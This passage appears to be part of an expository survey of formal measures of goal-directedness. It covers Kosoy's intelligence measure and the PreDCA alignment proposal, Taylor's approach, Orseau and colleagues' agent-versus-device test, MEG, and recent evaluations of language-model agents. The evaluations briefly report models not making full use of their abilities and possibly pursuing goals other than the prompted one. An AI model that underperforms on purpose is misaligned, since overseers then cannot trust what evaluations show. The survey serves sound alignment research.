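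In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only gestured towards the goal. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for policies trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, their method approaches the best possible inference relative to the mix of behaviours and rewards in the training data as those data grow. That mix therefore serves as the prior over pairs of behaviours and rewards, and it has to match the people the system later observes. In the main robot experiments, a simulator labelled 10,000 states with their rewards in each of 1,280 training tasks. Nobody has a comparable list of correct rewards for human lives, so someone would have to estimate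 them from sources such as stated preferences or facial expressions, which again requires assumptions about how those relate to what people want.

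## Kosoy's definition of goal-directed intelligence

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that nobody can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour without extra assumptions. Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents, thinks that behaviour may be enough if the agent is intelligent. Kosoy's definition is based on finding a goal and a prior that make the agent's behaviour hard to match. The score, called g, is that difficulty in bits minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and prior.

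The definition does not fix the goal in advance because some goals are so easy that an object with no intelligence can achieve them. If the goal is to keep a button pressed, a brick lying on the button is a perfect agent. The forum post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* calls this the degeneracy problem and suggests asking whether an agent is intelligent without first specifying its utility function.

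### Why simpler definitions fail

Every policy is optimal for some prior over environments and some utility function, because we can choose a dogmatic prior or contrive a utility function that rewards exactly what the policy does. Defining goal-directedness as optimality for some such pair would therefore make every policy goal-directed.

We could then require the policy to be much more complex than the utility function U and the prior ζ together, so that "it wants U and believes ζ" is a much shorter description of the behaviour than the policy itself. This is safer than a fixed limit on the length of U and ζ, because lengths depend on the universal machine. A limit of 1,000 bits would be strict in one language and generous in another.

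However, no optimal policy meets this demand if a program can compute the prior, because "the best policy for U and ζ" is a description of the policy and is only a constant longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. For example, suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the rules of chess, the goal of winning and a standard opponent, and another 200 to give the instructions for searching through all possible games. A perfect chess player then has a complexity of at most 1,200 bits.

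Kosoy's original solution was to penalize a program's running time as well as its length. Suppose a safe opens with a 200-bit key, and a short, fast program can check a key, but the only way to find the right one is by trial. An agent that opens the safe at the first attempt must either store the key or work it out beforehand by trying up to 2²⁰⁰ keys. Kosoy's penalty uses the logarithm of the running time, so if each doubling adds one bit, the search adds about as much to the penalty as storing the key.

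The full version penalizes five quantities, with weights that someone has to choose: the length of a program, the time and memory it needs to build the policy, and the time and memory the finished policy needs to run. For a neural network, building the policy would correspond to training.

Kosoy later realized that a definition without limits on computation is also possible. If ζ is a universal prior, no program can calculate its probabilities, so "the best policy for U and ζ" no longer describes a program that could run, and the complexity of that policy can be infinite.

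### The condition

In this version, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

K(π′) ≥ KL(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the universal prior, and K(π′) is the length of the shortest program that behaves like π′. The definition uses the simplest policy that does as well as π, so needless complexity in π does not raise its measured intelligence. The K(U) term penalizes complex goals, and the KL divergence term penalizes priors that differ from ζ₀.

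Suppose U takes 1,000 bits, the prior takes 500, and the simplest policy that does equally well takes 20,000. Then g is 20,000 − 500 − 1,000 = 18,500 bits under this reading of the agent. The agent's score is the highest g across all readings.

Consider a lookup table of arbitrary responses that also takes 20,000 bits. A utility function contrived to reward following the table has to contain the table, plus perhaps 50 bits of code to check the agent's actions against it. With ζ₀ as the prior, this utility function gives 20,000 − 20,050 = −50 bits. A utility function that assigns every outcome the same utility gives a slightly higher value. Both it and the simplest equally good policy take only a few bits, so g is about zero. Any policy can get about zero in this way.

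A policy's score also can't exceed the policy's own complexity, because every policy does as well as itself. The falling stone and the twitching creature have short policies, so they get low scores. But the score depends only on behaviour, so a table of all an intelligent agent's responses gets the same score as the agent.

Kosoy points out that, for a fixed U and ζ, g is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power applied to policies instead of outcomes. Policies are ordered by expected utility, and the baseline gives each one a weight of about 2^(−K). If the simplest policy that does as well as the agent takes 20,000 bits to specify, a random program does as well with a probability of roughly 2^(−20,000). The definition then subtracts the number of bits needed to specify the ordering, as Yudkowsky's message-length criterion does.

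### What an unusual prior should cost

Kosoy included the KL term to prevent hiding the policy in the prior, but in this form the term is too weak. Suppose an agent presses left or right according to 20,000 coin tosses. Consider a prior that gives almost all its weight to an environment that gives reward 1 at every step while the presses match these tosses, and 0 forever after the first mismatch. The remaining weight of 2⁻³⁰ goes to the universal prior ζ₀.

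With a discount factor of 0.999, even a policy that gets only the last toss wrong loses about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the maximum total reward. It can gain at most 2⁻³⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, by doing better in the other environments. Every policy that does as well as the agent must therefore reproduce all the tosses, which takes about 20,000 bits. The choice of prior reduces the score by at most 30 bits, because the prior still gives ζ₀ a weight of 2⁻³⁰. If the utility function takes 100 bits, the coin-tossing agent scores about 19,870, more than the agent with a real goal.

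As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, the remedy is to charge for describing the machine behind the prior. Kosoy does this in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, with a version called the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM):

g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

M is a universal machine, and its universal prior ζ_M serves as the agent's prior. The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π under U and ζ_M. K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program describing both U and M, and all complexities are defined relative to one fixed reference machine. Describing the coin-tossing agent's prior now takes about 20,000 bits, so the agent's score falls to around zero.

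### Changing the reference machine

Kosoy claims that switching reference machines changes g by at most a constant. This can be proved for the 2023 version. Suppose the switch changes every complexity by at most 300 bits. For a given U and M, the reference machine doesn't affect which policies do at least as well as π, so the complexity of the simplest such policy changes by at most 300 bits. K(U, M) also changes by at most 300 bits, so the score changes by at most 600 bits.

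If U and M together take 1,500 bits in the example, the agent's score of 18,500 stays between 17,900 and 19,100, but a score of 400 might disappear.

A score that is infinite on one machine is infinite on every machine. Kosoy calls a policy with an infinite score perfectly goal-directed, which means that no computable policy gets as much expected utility. Such a policy must be optimal, because if a better one existed, a program could beat it by storing a long enough table of the better policy's moves. A perfectly goal-directed policy can't be computable, so every real system has a finite score.

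Legg and Hutter's measure is much more sensitive to the choice of prior than Kosoy's. It applies one prior to every agent, whereas Kosoy's definition uses the prior that best suits each agent and subtracts a penalty for that prior's complexity. If Legg and Hutter's measure uses the same dogmatic prior as the robot that never leaves the kitchen, the robot can get almost the highest score. Its g in Kosoy's definition is close to zero, because "stay in the kitchen" is a short policy.

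But the inferred goal can change even when the score is stable. Suppose a second reading of the same agent, with a different utility function, scores 18,400. A new machine could lower the first reading's score by 100 bits and raise the second's by 100, putting the second ahead. Two observers could then agree that the agent is highly intelligent but disagree about its goal. If each score can move by 600 bits, any lead under 1,200 bits could be reversed.

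*The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* raises this question for a variant in which the agent's prior is known. Kosoy doesn't expect a rock to have a stable goal, but hopes that an agent with a very high score does.

### Wrappers and short optimizers

One commenter argued that no policy could be much more complex than its goal. The contrived reward function is the policy in a small wrapper of code, so any way of shortening one seems to shorten the other.

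Kosoy replied that this is true of the contrived reward function but not of others. To score high, a policy needs a different utility function that is much shorter than any policy that serves it equally well. This answers the objection, because the wrapper shows that every policy has at least one worthless interpretation, and the definition ignores that interpretation if a better one exists.

A more serious objection, raised in the comments on *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, is that programs that explicitly search for the best action can be very short. Consider an approximation of AIXI that pursues U with a search of size n. Its description must specify U, the prior, the search procedure and n. Even an unimaginably large n can have a short description, for example as a value of the Ackermann function. If the search procedure takes 200 bits and n takes 50, the policy scores at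 most 250 under its real goal, although it optimizes extremely well. The commenter expects the policy to score low under other interpretations of its goal too, but has no proof.

The same limit seems to apply to people. If, under a person's own prior, such a search would serve the person's goals at least as well as the person does, the person scores at most 250 under that reading. A score in the thousands would require beating every short program, however long it runs, which no physical system is likely to do. Without computing limits, people may therefore score only a few hundred bits higher than stones, which may be no more than the difference between two reasonable machines.

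Kosoy accepts the objection and expects this version to be only a toy model. A realistic one would penalize computation and replace the universal prior with one that favours hypotheses that require little computation.

The score depends heavily on the size of the penalties. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁵ possible positions, so at one bit per doubling, searching all of them adds a penalty of about 150 bits. Together with the 200 bits for the search instructions, this would limit a perfect chess player's score to about 350 bits under the goal of winning, ignoring the penalty for memory. At ten bits per doubling, the limit would be about 1,700 bits. Kosoy claims that raising the penalties can reduce a score by at most a constant, but the chess example shows that it can increase the score a lot.

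### Whether intelligence determines the goal

Here is the status of the main statements about g. The first two follow directly from the 2023 definition.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A policy's score is at most its own complexity, plus a constant | Proved |
| A new reference machine changes the score by at most a constant | Proved |
| If a program generates policies at random, their average score is at most about the program's complexity | Conjecture |
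| Counting all the policies that do as well, instead of taking the simplest, changes the score by at most a constant | Open |
| For infinitely many n, some policy with n internal states has a score that grows in proportion to n | Open |
| Highly intelligent policies have essentially one goal | False as first formalized; other versions may hold |

The last statement conflicts with Armstrong and Mindermann's view. Suppose a policy scores at least g under two readings, (U, ζ) and (U′, ζ′). Kosoy conjectured that if g is high enough, an agent that pursued U′ perfectly with the prior ζ′ would also do almost as well as possible at U under the prior ζ. If so, an observer who chose the wrong reading would do little harm.

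A commenter objected that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that the aim is to serve the agent's goal, which might not require identifying it. If the observed agent is already optimal, a helper can copy it. The interesting case is a helper with more computing power than the agent. Kosoy added that the formal statement was probably false, although another version might work.

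The 2023 overview proposes a more precise version. If the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, the functions should be "locally equivalent", meaning that near any infinite history, one function equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

A reader asked whether squaring all the utilities would be a counterexample, since it leaves the best outcome unchanged. Kosoy said no, because squaring changes expected utilities. An agent that values three outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1 is indifferent between the middle one and an even gamble on the other two. After squaring, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.25 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

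The reader's other question did refute the conjecture. In Go, rating one strange losing position at −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed and gave a general counterexample. If the policy never takes some action, the utility of everything that could follow that action can be set to zero. The policy is still optimal, but the new utility function differs greatly from the original. This matters for a helper that can do things the agent never tries, since the helper would need to know how good the results would be.

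Kosoy's disagreement with Armstrong and Mindermann comes partly from the choice of planners, since Kosoy's definition considers only agents that maximize expected utility, perhaps imperfectly. It therefore excludes their anti-greedy planner, and their other degenerate pairs score about zero. In their terms, restricting the planners this way is a normative assumption. The restriction also means that the definition can represent a systematic human bias only as a strange prior, a strange goal or a lower score.

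### Finding an AI system's user

Kosoy's alignment proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), uses this measure to work out whom an AI should help and what that person wants. PreDCA relies on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges a policy by the worst case in the set. In the physicalist version, a hypothesis describes the whole universe together with the results of computations, and the agent is one of the programs the universe runs.

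We can test whether the universe runs a program by asking whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. If a calculator is working out whether a large number is prime, a different answer would change its display. If nothing in the world depends on the answer, we have no reason to think the program is running.

For a program G and a utility function U, the physicalist version of g is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as G. This requires a prior over hypotheses and a baseline distribution over policies, and Kosoy suggests simplicity priors for both. The probability that G has the goal U is then proportional to

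2^(g(G | U) − K(U)).

Because the score is in the exponent, an AI could be practically certain of a person's goal on one universal machine and just as certain of a different goal on another.

The baseline over policies also matters. A reader of a summary of PreDCA noticed that if all sequences of actions were equally likely, a contrived goal might score higher than an ordinary one. Suppose a person makes a million yes-or-no choices, following a policy that takes 20,000 bits to describe. A random sequence matches all of them with probability 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so the goal of doing exactly what this person does scores about 1,000,000 − 20,000 = 980,000 bits. An ordinary goal that takes 1,000 bits to describe would score higher only if fewer than one sequence in 2⁹⁸¹'⁰⁰⁰ served it at least as well. With a simplicity baseline, a random program matches the person with probability of at least about 2⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰,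 so the contrived goal loses its advantage.

PreDCA would then work in these steps:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, find the running programs that count as agents.
2. Pick out the AI's precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently.
3. Reject hypotheses with suspicious precursors, such as someone who is simulating the AI's world in order to manipulate it.
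4. Identify the user among the remaining precursors, for example as the one who sees the AI's output most directly.
5. Pursue the goal that the user had before the AI could influence them.

*The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* calls a later version Physicalist Superimitation and describes it as informal. It also points out that the AI can presumably infer a goal almost perfectly only from an extremely intelligent agent, which is already optimal and needs no help. With a less intelligent agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. To address this, Kosoy suggests giving the AI an advantage over the user, such as more actions, better observations or greater computing power.

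The original physicalist theory also restricted which goals an agent could have. It required that running more computations never makes things worse, so no outcome could be worse than the destruction of the universe. Many people think some lives are worse than death, and the theory gave their goals zero weight. The 2023 overview reports a "seemingly satisfactory solution" to this problem.

### Taylor's approach

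Jessica Taylor's *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* proposes measuring an agent's intelligence first and then looking for its goals. Taylor roughly defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any final goal, such as obtaining energy. An agent that wants paperclips can be intelligent without making staples. It would collect energy much as an agent that wants staples would, and the two would differ mainly in what they eventually made. That difference is a natural candidate for what we call a goal.

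In a small example, an agent begins in a start state, then moves to a left or right state and stays there forever. The agent gives each state a value and always moves to the most valuable state it can reach. The values of left and right can be any numbers, but the value of the start must equal the larger of the two. We can therefore treat the two free values as the agent's utility function.

In a larger environment, it is harder to tell which changes to an agent would alter its goal but not its intelligence. For example, adding a habit of digging ditches and refilling them makes the agent less effective at almost everything.

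Goals and intelligence may not be fully independent. An agent that wants to die as soon as possible scores low on Taylor's measure, as does a very impatient one that never takes time to gather resources. Other goals might raise the score. For example, Taylor imagines agents that believe in Newtonian physics and like to build arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, quantum computers.

Taylor's definition avoids program lengths but still needs a prior. We have to weight goals to say whether something helps with "almost any" goal, and weight environments to say what an agent "tends to" achieve. Taylor notes that even an apparently neutral, maximum-entropy distribution over goals depends on how we parameterize them. If we spread the weight evenly over goals stated in terms of quantum mechanics, a typical agent may seem to a Newtonian observer to have very specific preferences.

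One commenter objected that convergent instrumental goals make sense only in tasks with several steps, whereas intelligence should also cover answering a single question. Taylor replied that multi-step tasks matter most for AI risk, but acknowledged that a more general definition might exist. Another commenter pointed out that two equally capable agents may control different parts of the world, and that what they control overlaps more as they become more powerful. Taylor's measure may therefore work best for very capable agents, while the ranking of weaker ones could depend on which resources we count.

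## Two tests of whether a system has a goal

Nobody can compute Kosoy's score exactly, because it requires a search through all utility functions and universal machines. Two other tests are easier to apply. In both, an observer checks whether the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour better than an alternative hypothesis that mentions no goal, so the result depends on the alternative.

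Both tests build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between two ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses what we know about the system's construction and the laws of physics. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. The physical stance works better for a thrown stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it heats when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be warm" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

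### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the two stances into competing hypotheses. A device is a rule that gives a probability for each action, depending on what has happened so far. An agent has a utility function and usually takes the best action for it. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all devices, weighted by their prior, and M_g the same for agents. With even starting odds, Bayes' rule gives

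P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

For the experiments, they built a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. The system moves one square at a time, in any of four directions. The two hypotheses are:

- Agents want to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon has a prior weight of 1/4. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. All values of ε between 0 and 1 are equally likely.
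- Devices react only to their last move and to what is in the square in front of them, which gives 24 possible situations. In each situation, every way of dividing the probability among the four moves is equally likely.

The table shows −ln M_d and −ln M_g for five trajectories. A lower number means a better prediction, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
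|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 12 to 1 for a device |

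(The posterior that the paper prints for the wall-follower doesn't match its likelihoods, so the odds here come from the likelihoods.)

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of an agent than the perfect route to the magenta one, because it is longer and the devices predict it poorly.

Neither hypothesis fits the random walk well. Assigning a probability of 1/4 to each of the four possible moves would give a log loss of 138.6 nats over the 100 steps, which is lower than that of either mixture. With only the two hypotheses, the posterior probability that the system is a device is 92 per cent. If "it moves at random" were added as a third hypothesis with the same prior as the other two, its posterior would be about 95 per cent.

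In another experiment, the system heads for the magenta balloon, changes course before reaching it and goes to the green one. The log loss on this trajectory is 64.5 nats for devices and 92.1 for agents with one fixed goal, so the odds are about a trillion to 1 for a device. Orseau and colleagues then allow agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. The log loss for agents on the same trajectory falls to 30.3 nats, and the odds become 700 trillion to 1 for an agent.

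### Reversing the verdict on one walk

As a smaller example of this, suppose a system already facing right takes 20 steps forward along an empty corridor. The magenta balloon is still ahead of it, and the other three are behind.

An agent whose goal is the magenta balloon makes 20 best moves in a row with probability (1 − ε)²⁰, which averages 1/21 over all values of ε. That goal has a weight of 1/4, and the other goals contribute almost nothing, so M_g is about 1/84.

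A device is in the same situation at every step. The mixture assigns a probability of 1/4 to the first step being to the right, 2/5 to the second, 3/6 to the third and so on, as it updates on the device's earlier steps. Over 20 steps, these probabilities multiply to 1/1,771, so the odds are 21 to 1 in favor of an agent.

But "it keeps walking right" describes the walk perfectly. The device mixture predicts it badly because its prior spreads the weight over all degrees of randomness and gives none to devices that always make the same move. If we add such devices to the class and give them half the weight, split equally among the four moves, M_d rises to at least 1/8 and the odds become more than 10 to 1 in favor of a device.

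Changing the prior over goals can also reverse the verdict. Suppose we keep the original devices but allow many other goals, and each balloon goal takes 4 bits to describe. With a weight of 2⁻⁴ per goal, M_g is 1/336, and the odds are still 5 to 1 for an agent. If we double the penalty, giving each goal a weight of 2⁻⁸, M_g falls to 1/5,376, and the odds are 3 to 1 for a device.

Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty in this way for one general version of their test. The simplest general version uses a universal prior over all computable devices. Some of these devices can plan, and an interpreter can turn the description of any agent into the description of a device. If the interpreter is 10 bits long, M_d is always at least M_g/1,024, so the probability that the system is an agent can't exceed about 99.9 per cent, however long we watch. On a machine that needs a longer interpreter,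 the limit is closer to 100 per cent.

A speed prior weakens this effect by also penalizing devices for the time they take to run. But it doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. The doubled penalty on goals is meant to compensate for this. The problem doesn't arise in the gridworld, because the devices there can't see past the next square.

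Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is subjective, and that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

### Predicting behaviour better than chance

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaces the device mixture with uniformly random action. For a policy π and a utility function U,

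MEG_U(π) = the highest value, over all β, of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)].

The sum covers all decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and the average is over what happens under π. The policy π_β is a noisy maximizer of U. For a single decision, it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). It is the most random policy that achieves its level of expected utility, an idea that comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

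Suppose a system chooses once among four actions. Action A has utility 1, and B, C and D have utility 0. The system chooses A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best-fitting noisy maximizer has e^β = 7 and the same probabilities. Its average log-probability is 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.1 = −0.94, compared with ln(1/4) = −1.39 for random action. MEG is the difference, 0.45 nats.

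If the system always chose A, MEG would be ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the maximum for four actions. If it chose at random, MEG would be 0.

Regularities unrelated to U don't add to MEG. Suppose the system chooses A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Its policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy is now 0.78 nats. But U is the same for B, C and D, so the noisy maximizer still gives each a probability of 0.1, and MEG is still 0.45. In general, MEG is the policy's KL divergence from the uniform policy minus its KL divergence from the best-fitting noisy maximizer.

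MEG stays the same if we multiply every utility by 2, because the best β halves. It also stays the same if we change the sign of every utility, because β can be negative. A policy that always gets the worst possible result can therefore be as goal-directed as one that always gets the best. Their scores are equal if exactly one policy is best and exactly one is worst. In the example, three actions are equally bad, so always choosing B, one of the three, scores only 0.29 nats. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give policies that do worse than random a negative score. For a known U, this would distinguish an agent that maximizes U from one that minimizes it. But if we had to search for U, we could fit the policy with either U or −U, as Armstrong and Mindermann found.

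The uniform baseline has the same problem as counting outcomes to measure optimization power. If we record only whether the system chose A, there are two actions instead of four, so the score for choosing A with probability 0.7 falls from 0.45 to 0.08 nats, and the score for always choosing A falls from 1.39 to 0.69. The uniform baseline also doesn't account for what systems usually do. If A were the default option and systems without a goal chose it 70 per cent of the time, a baseline built from their behaviour would give our system a score of zero.

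The result also depends on how mistakes are modeled. Suppose D is a disaster with a utility of −100, and the system still chooses A with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A noisy maximizer that often chose A would almost never choose D, so the best fit is now a nearly random policy, and MEG is only 0.08 nats. In Orseau and colleagues' model, all mistakes are equally likely, however bad their outcomes, so making D a disaster would not change the result.

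### When the utility function is unknown

If we don't know U, we can choose a class of utility functions and take the highest MEG that any of them gives. We can also choose a set of target variables and allow every utility function that depends only on them. For example, if we suspect that a content recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but don't know in which direction, we can use those preferences as the target variable.

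In the paper's main example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69. If the target variable is "gets the cheese", we don't have to assume the mouse likes cheese.

The choice of variables can determine the result. If the target variables include the system's own actions, every policy that never randomizes gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. For example, a system might make 20 choices among four actions by following a list that someone made by rolling a die. A utility function that rewards following the list gives the system a score of 20 ln 4, or 27.7 nats.

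In a Bayesian comparison like Orseau and colleagues', the prior over goals would cancel this gain, just as the bits needed to describe a favourite sequence cancelled the coin's score in Yudkowsky's measure. MEG takes the best utility function in the class and subtracts nothing for the size of the class. MacDermott and colleagues instead avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the target variables, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative. They say that, for the same reason, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very informative.

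We can also miss a goal by leaving out the variable the goal concerns. A low score therefore means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

One theorem makes the choice of variables easier. If a system's actions can affect a distant variable only through some nearer ones, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variables as towards the distant one. A system with a goal for next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow. So we can find evidence of a goal without looking far ahead, but we can't use MEG to distinguish a means of this kind from an end.

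### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, and a cliff runs along the top row between the two. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one square further up than its action would take it. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

Each policy received two scores, one for the actual reward and one for the best utility function that a small neural network could find. The network could give any utility to each square. One experiment made the task progressively easier by enlarging the goal region, and measured the optimal policy at each size.

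| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal is easier, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. The second score stays high, though, because the optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares and so looks like the policy of an agent that wants only those squares. An observer who knew the true goal would rate the agent about half as goal-directed as an observer who had to guess it would.

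The highest score in a class that includes the actual reward can't be lower than the score for that reward. The estimate in the first row is lower, probably because the network's search didn't find the best utility function. The search gives only a lower bound on MEG.

In the other experiment, the agent acted at random with probability ε and optimally otherwise. At ε = 0.1, MEG was 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function found. At ε = 0.5, the scores were 0.2 and 2.9, and at ε = 0.9 both were below 0.1.

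The drop from 37.8 to 2.4 is large for an agent that still acts optimally 90 per cent of the time, and it probably has the same cause as in the disaster example. Random moves near a cliff lose a lot of reward, so a noisy maximizer of the actual reward would rarely make them. The network can learn a utility function that penalizes these mistakes less. If MEG had used the near-greedy model of Orseau and colleagues, the policy would have fitted the actual reward almost perfectly.

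MacDermott and colleagues list other limits. The observer has to be able to run different policies in the environment, and the calculation may be too slow for large environments. The score also covers only situations the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them to different parts of the environment. A goal that predicts behaviour in one environment may fail to predict it in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this problem for an observer who doesn't know how the agent models the world. Such an observer can only narrow down what the agent might do under new conditions.

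### Policies that suit many goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't look for the single goal that fits best. They define the goal-directedness of a policy π as

G(π) = P(π | someone drew a reward function at random and solved for it) / P(π | someone drew a policy at random).

With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 policies that never randomize. If a policy has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the first procedure, its score is about 1,049. The formula is like Orseau and colleagues' odds, with uniformly random policies as the only devices.

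The prior is now the distribution we draw reward functions from. Xu and Rivera try one prior that gives an independent random reward to every transition between states, and another that gives rewards to only a few transitions. They treat the second as a preference for simple goals.

The two probabilities are hard to calculate directly, so G is estimated by training a classifier to tell apart policies generated in the two ways. If the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from a reward function, then G is p/(1 − p). In small environments where the system can always stay in place, policies that came from reward functions did so less often and kept more options open.

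This worked less well in environments with random transition probabilities. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions for such an environment, and no optimal policy came up more than three times. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so the ratio could barely distinguish the two. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, random goals favour some behaviours over others only if the environment has structure.

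Xu and Rivera also criticize their own baseline. Almost any purposeful policy is easy to distinguish from a uniformly random one, so the classifier's outputs may all be close to 0 or 1. They suggest using intermediate baselines, such as policies for dense reward functions when measuring policies for sparse ones, and multiplying the ratios.

They extended the idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B by fine-tuning some copies on every token of a text and others on only a few random tokens. A classifier could tell the copies apart from their internal activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. Training on few tokens therefore leaves a recognizable trace, though this doesn't show that the trace is a goal.

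### Tests on language models

When researchers test a language model, they usually set the goal themselves in the prompt, so they don't need a prior over goals. They still have to choose a baseline.

The simplest baseline is the amount of work requested. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents for a set number of items and used an external program to count the valid, distinct ones. Success depended heavily on the software around the model. In some settings, agents with standard control software completed no tasks, while agents whose software tracked the remaining work completed 25 to 50 per cent.

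A model may also fail because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore use two baselines:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

The researchers estimate the model's abilities by testing it on parts of the task. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors there to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the full task.

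Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.4 cm and the model's actual towers 17.1 cm. Then GD is 2.1/2.4, or 0.88. If we replace the random builder with a careless one that measures each block once and whose towers average 17.0 cm, GD falls to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

Most of the models, which were from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. All the models took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something about the model and not only about the task.

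The method assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the full task. If a model is equally careless on both, the researchers will underestimate its abilities, and it will look fully goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues also point out that they assess only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal from its training, such as giving short answers.

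*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a model with an optimal planner. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigated grids that it could see in full. It chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent on 15 by 15 grids.

With a useless key added to a grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. These moves are errors if the model's goal is the one in the prompt, but progress if its goal is to collect keys.

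The researchers then changed the baseline to allow for false beliefs. They trained a small network to decode a map of the grid from the model's internal activations and calculated the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the true map were right on the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

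We can't judge how strong this evidence is without knowing how often a wrong map would justify a wrong move by chance. There are only four moves, and in open grids two of them are often optimal. Over all moves, the decoded map fitted the model's behaviour slightly worse than the true map, at 82.5 per cent against about 87. The fit improved when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but each additional position can also make more moves count as optimal.

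*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers the same model's goal as well as its beliefs. It uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL that looks one step ahead and bases each state's value on the model's activations. The inferred values predicted 29.2 per cent of the model's moves in new states when it had to answer without reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it had reasoned, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

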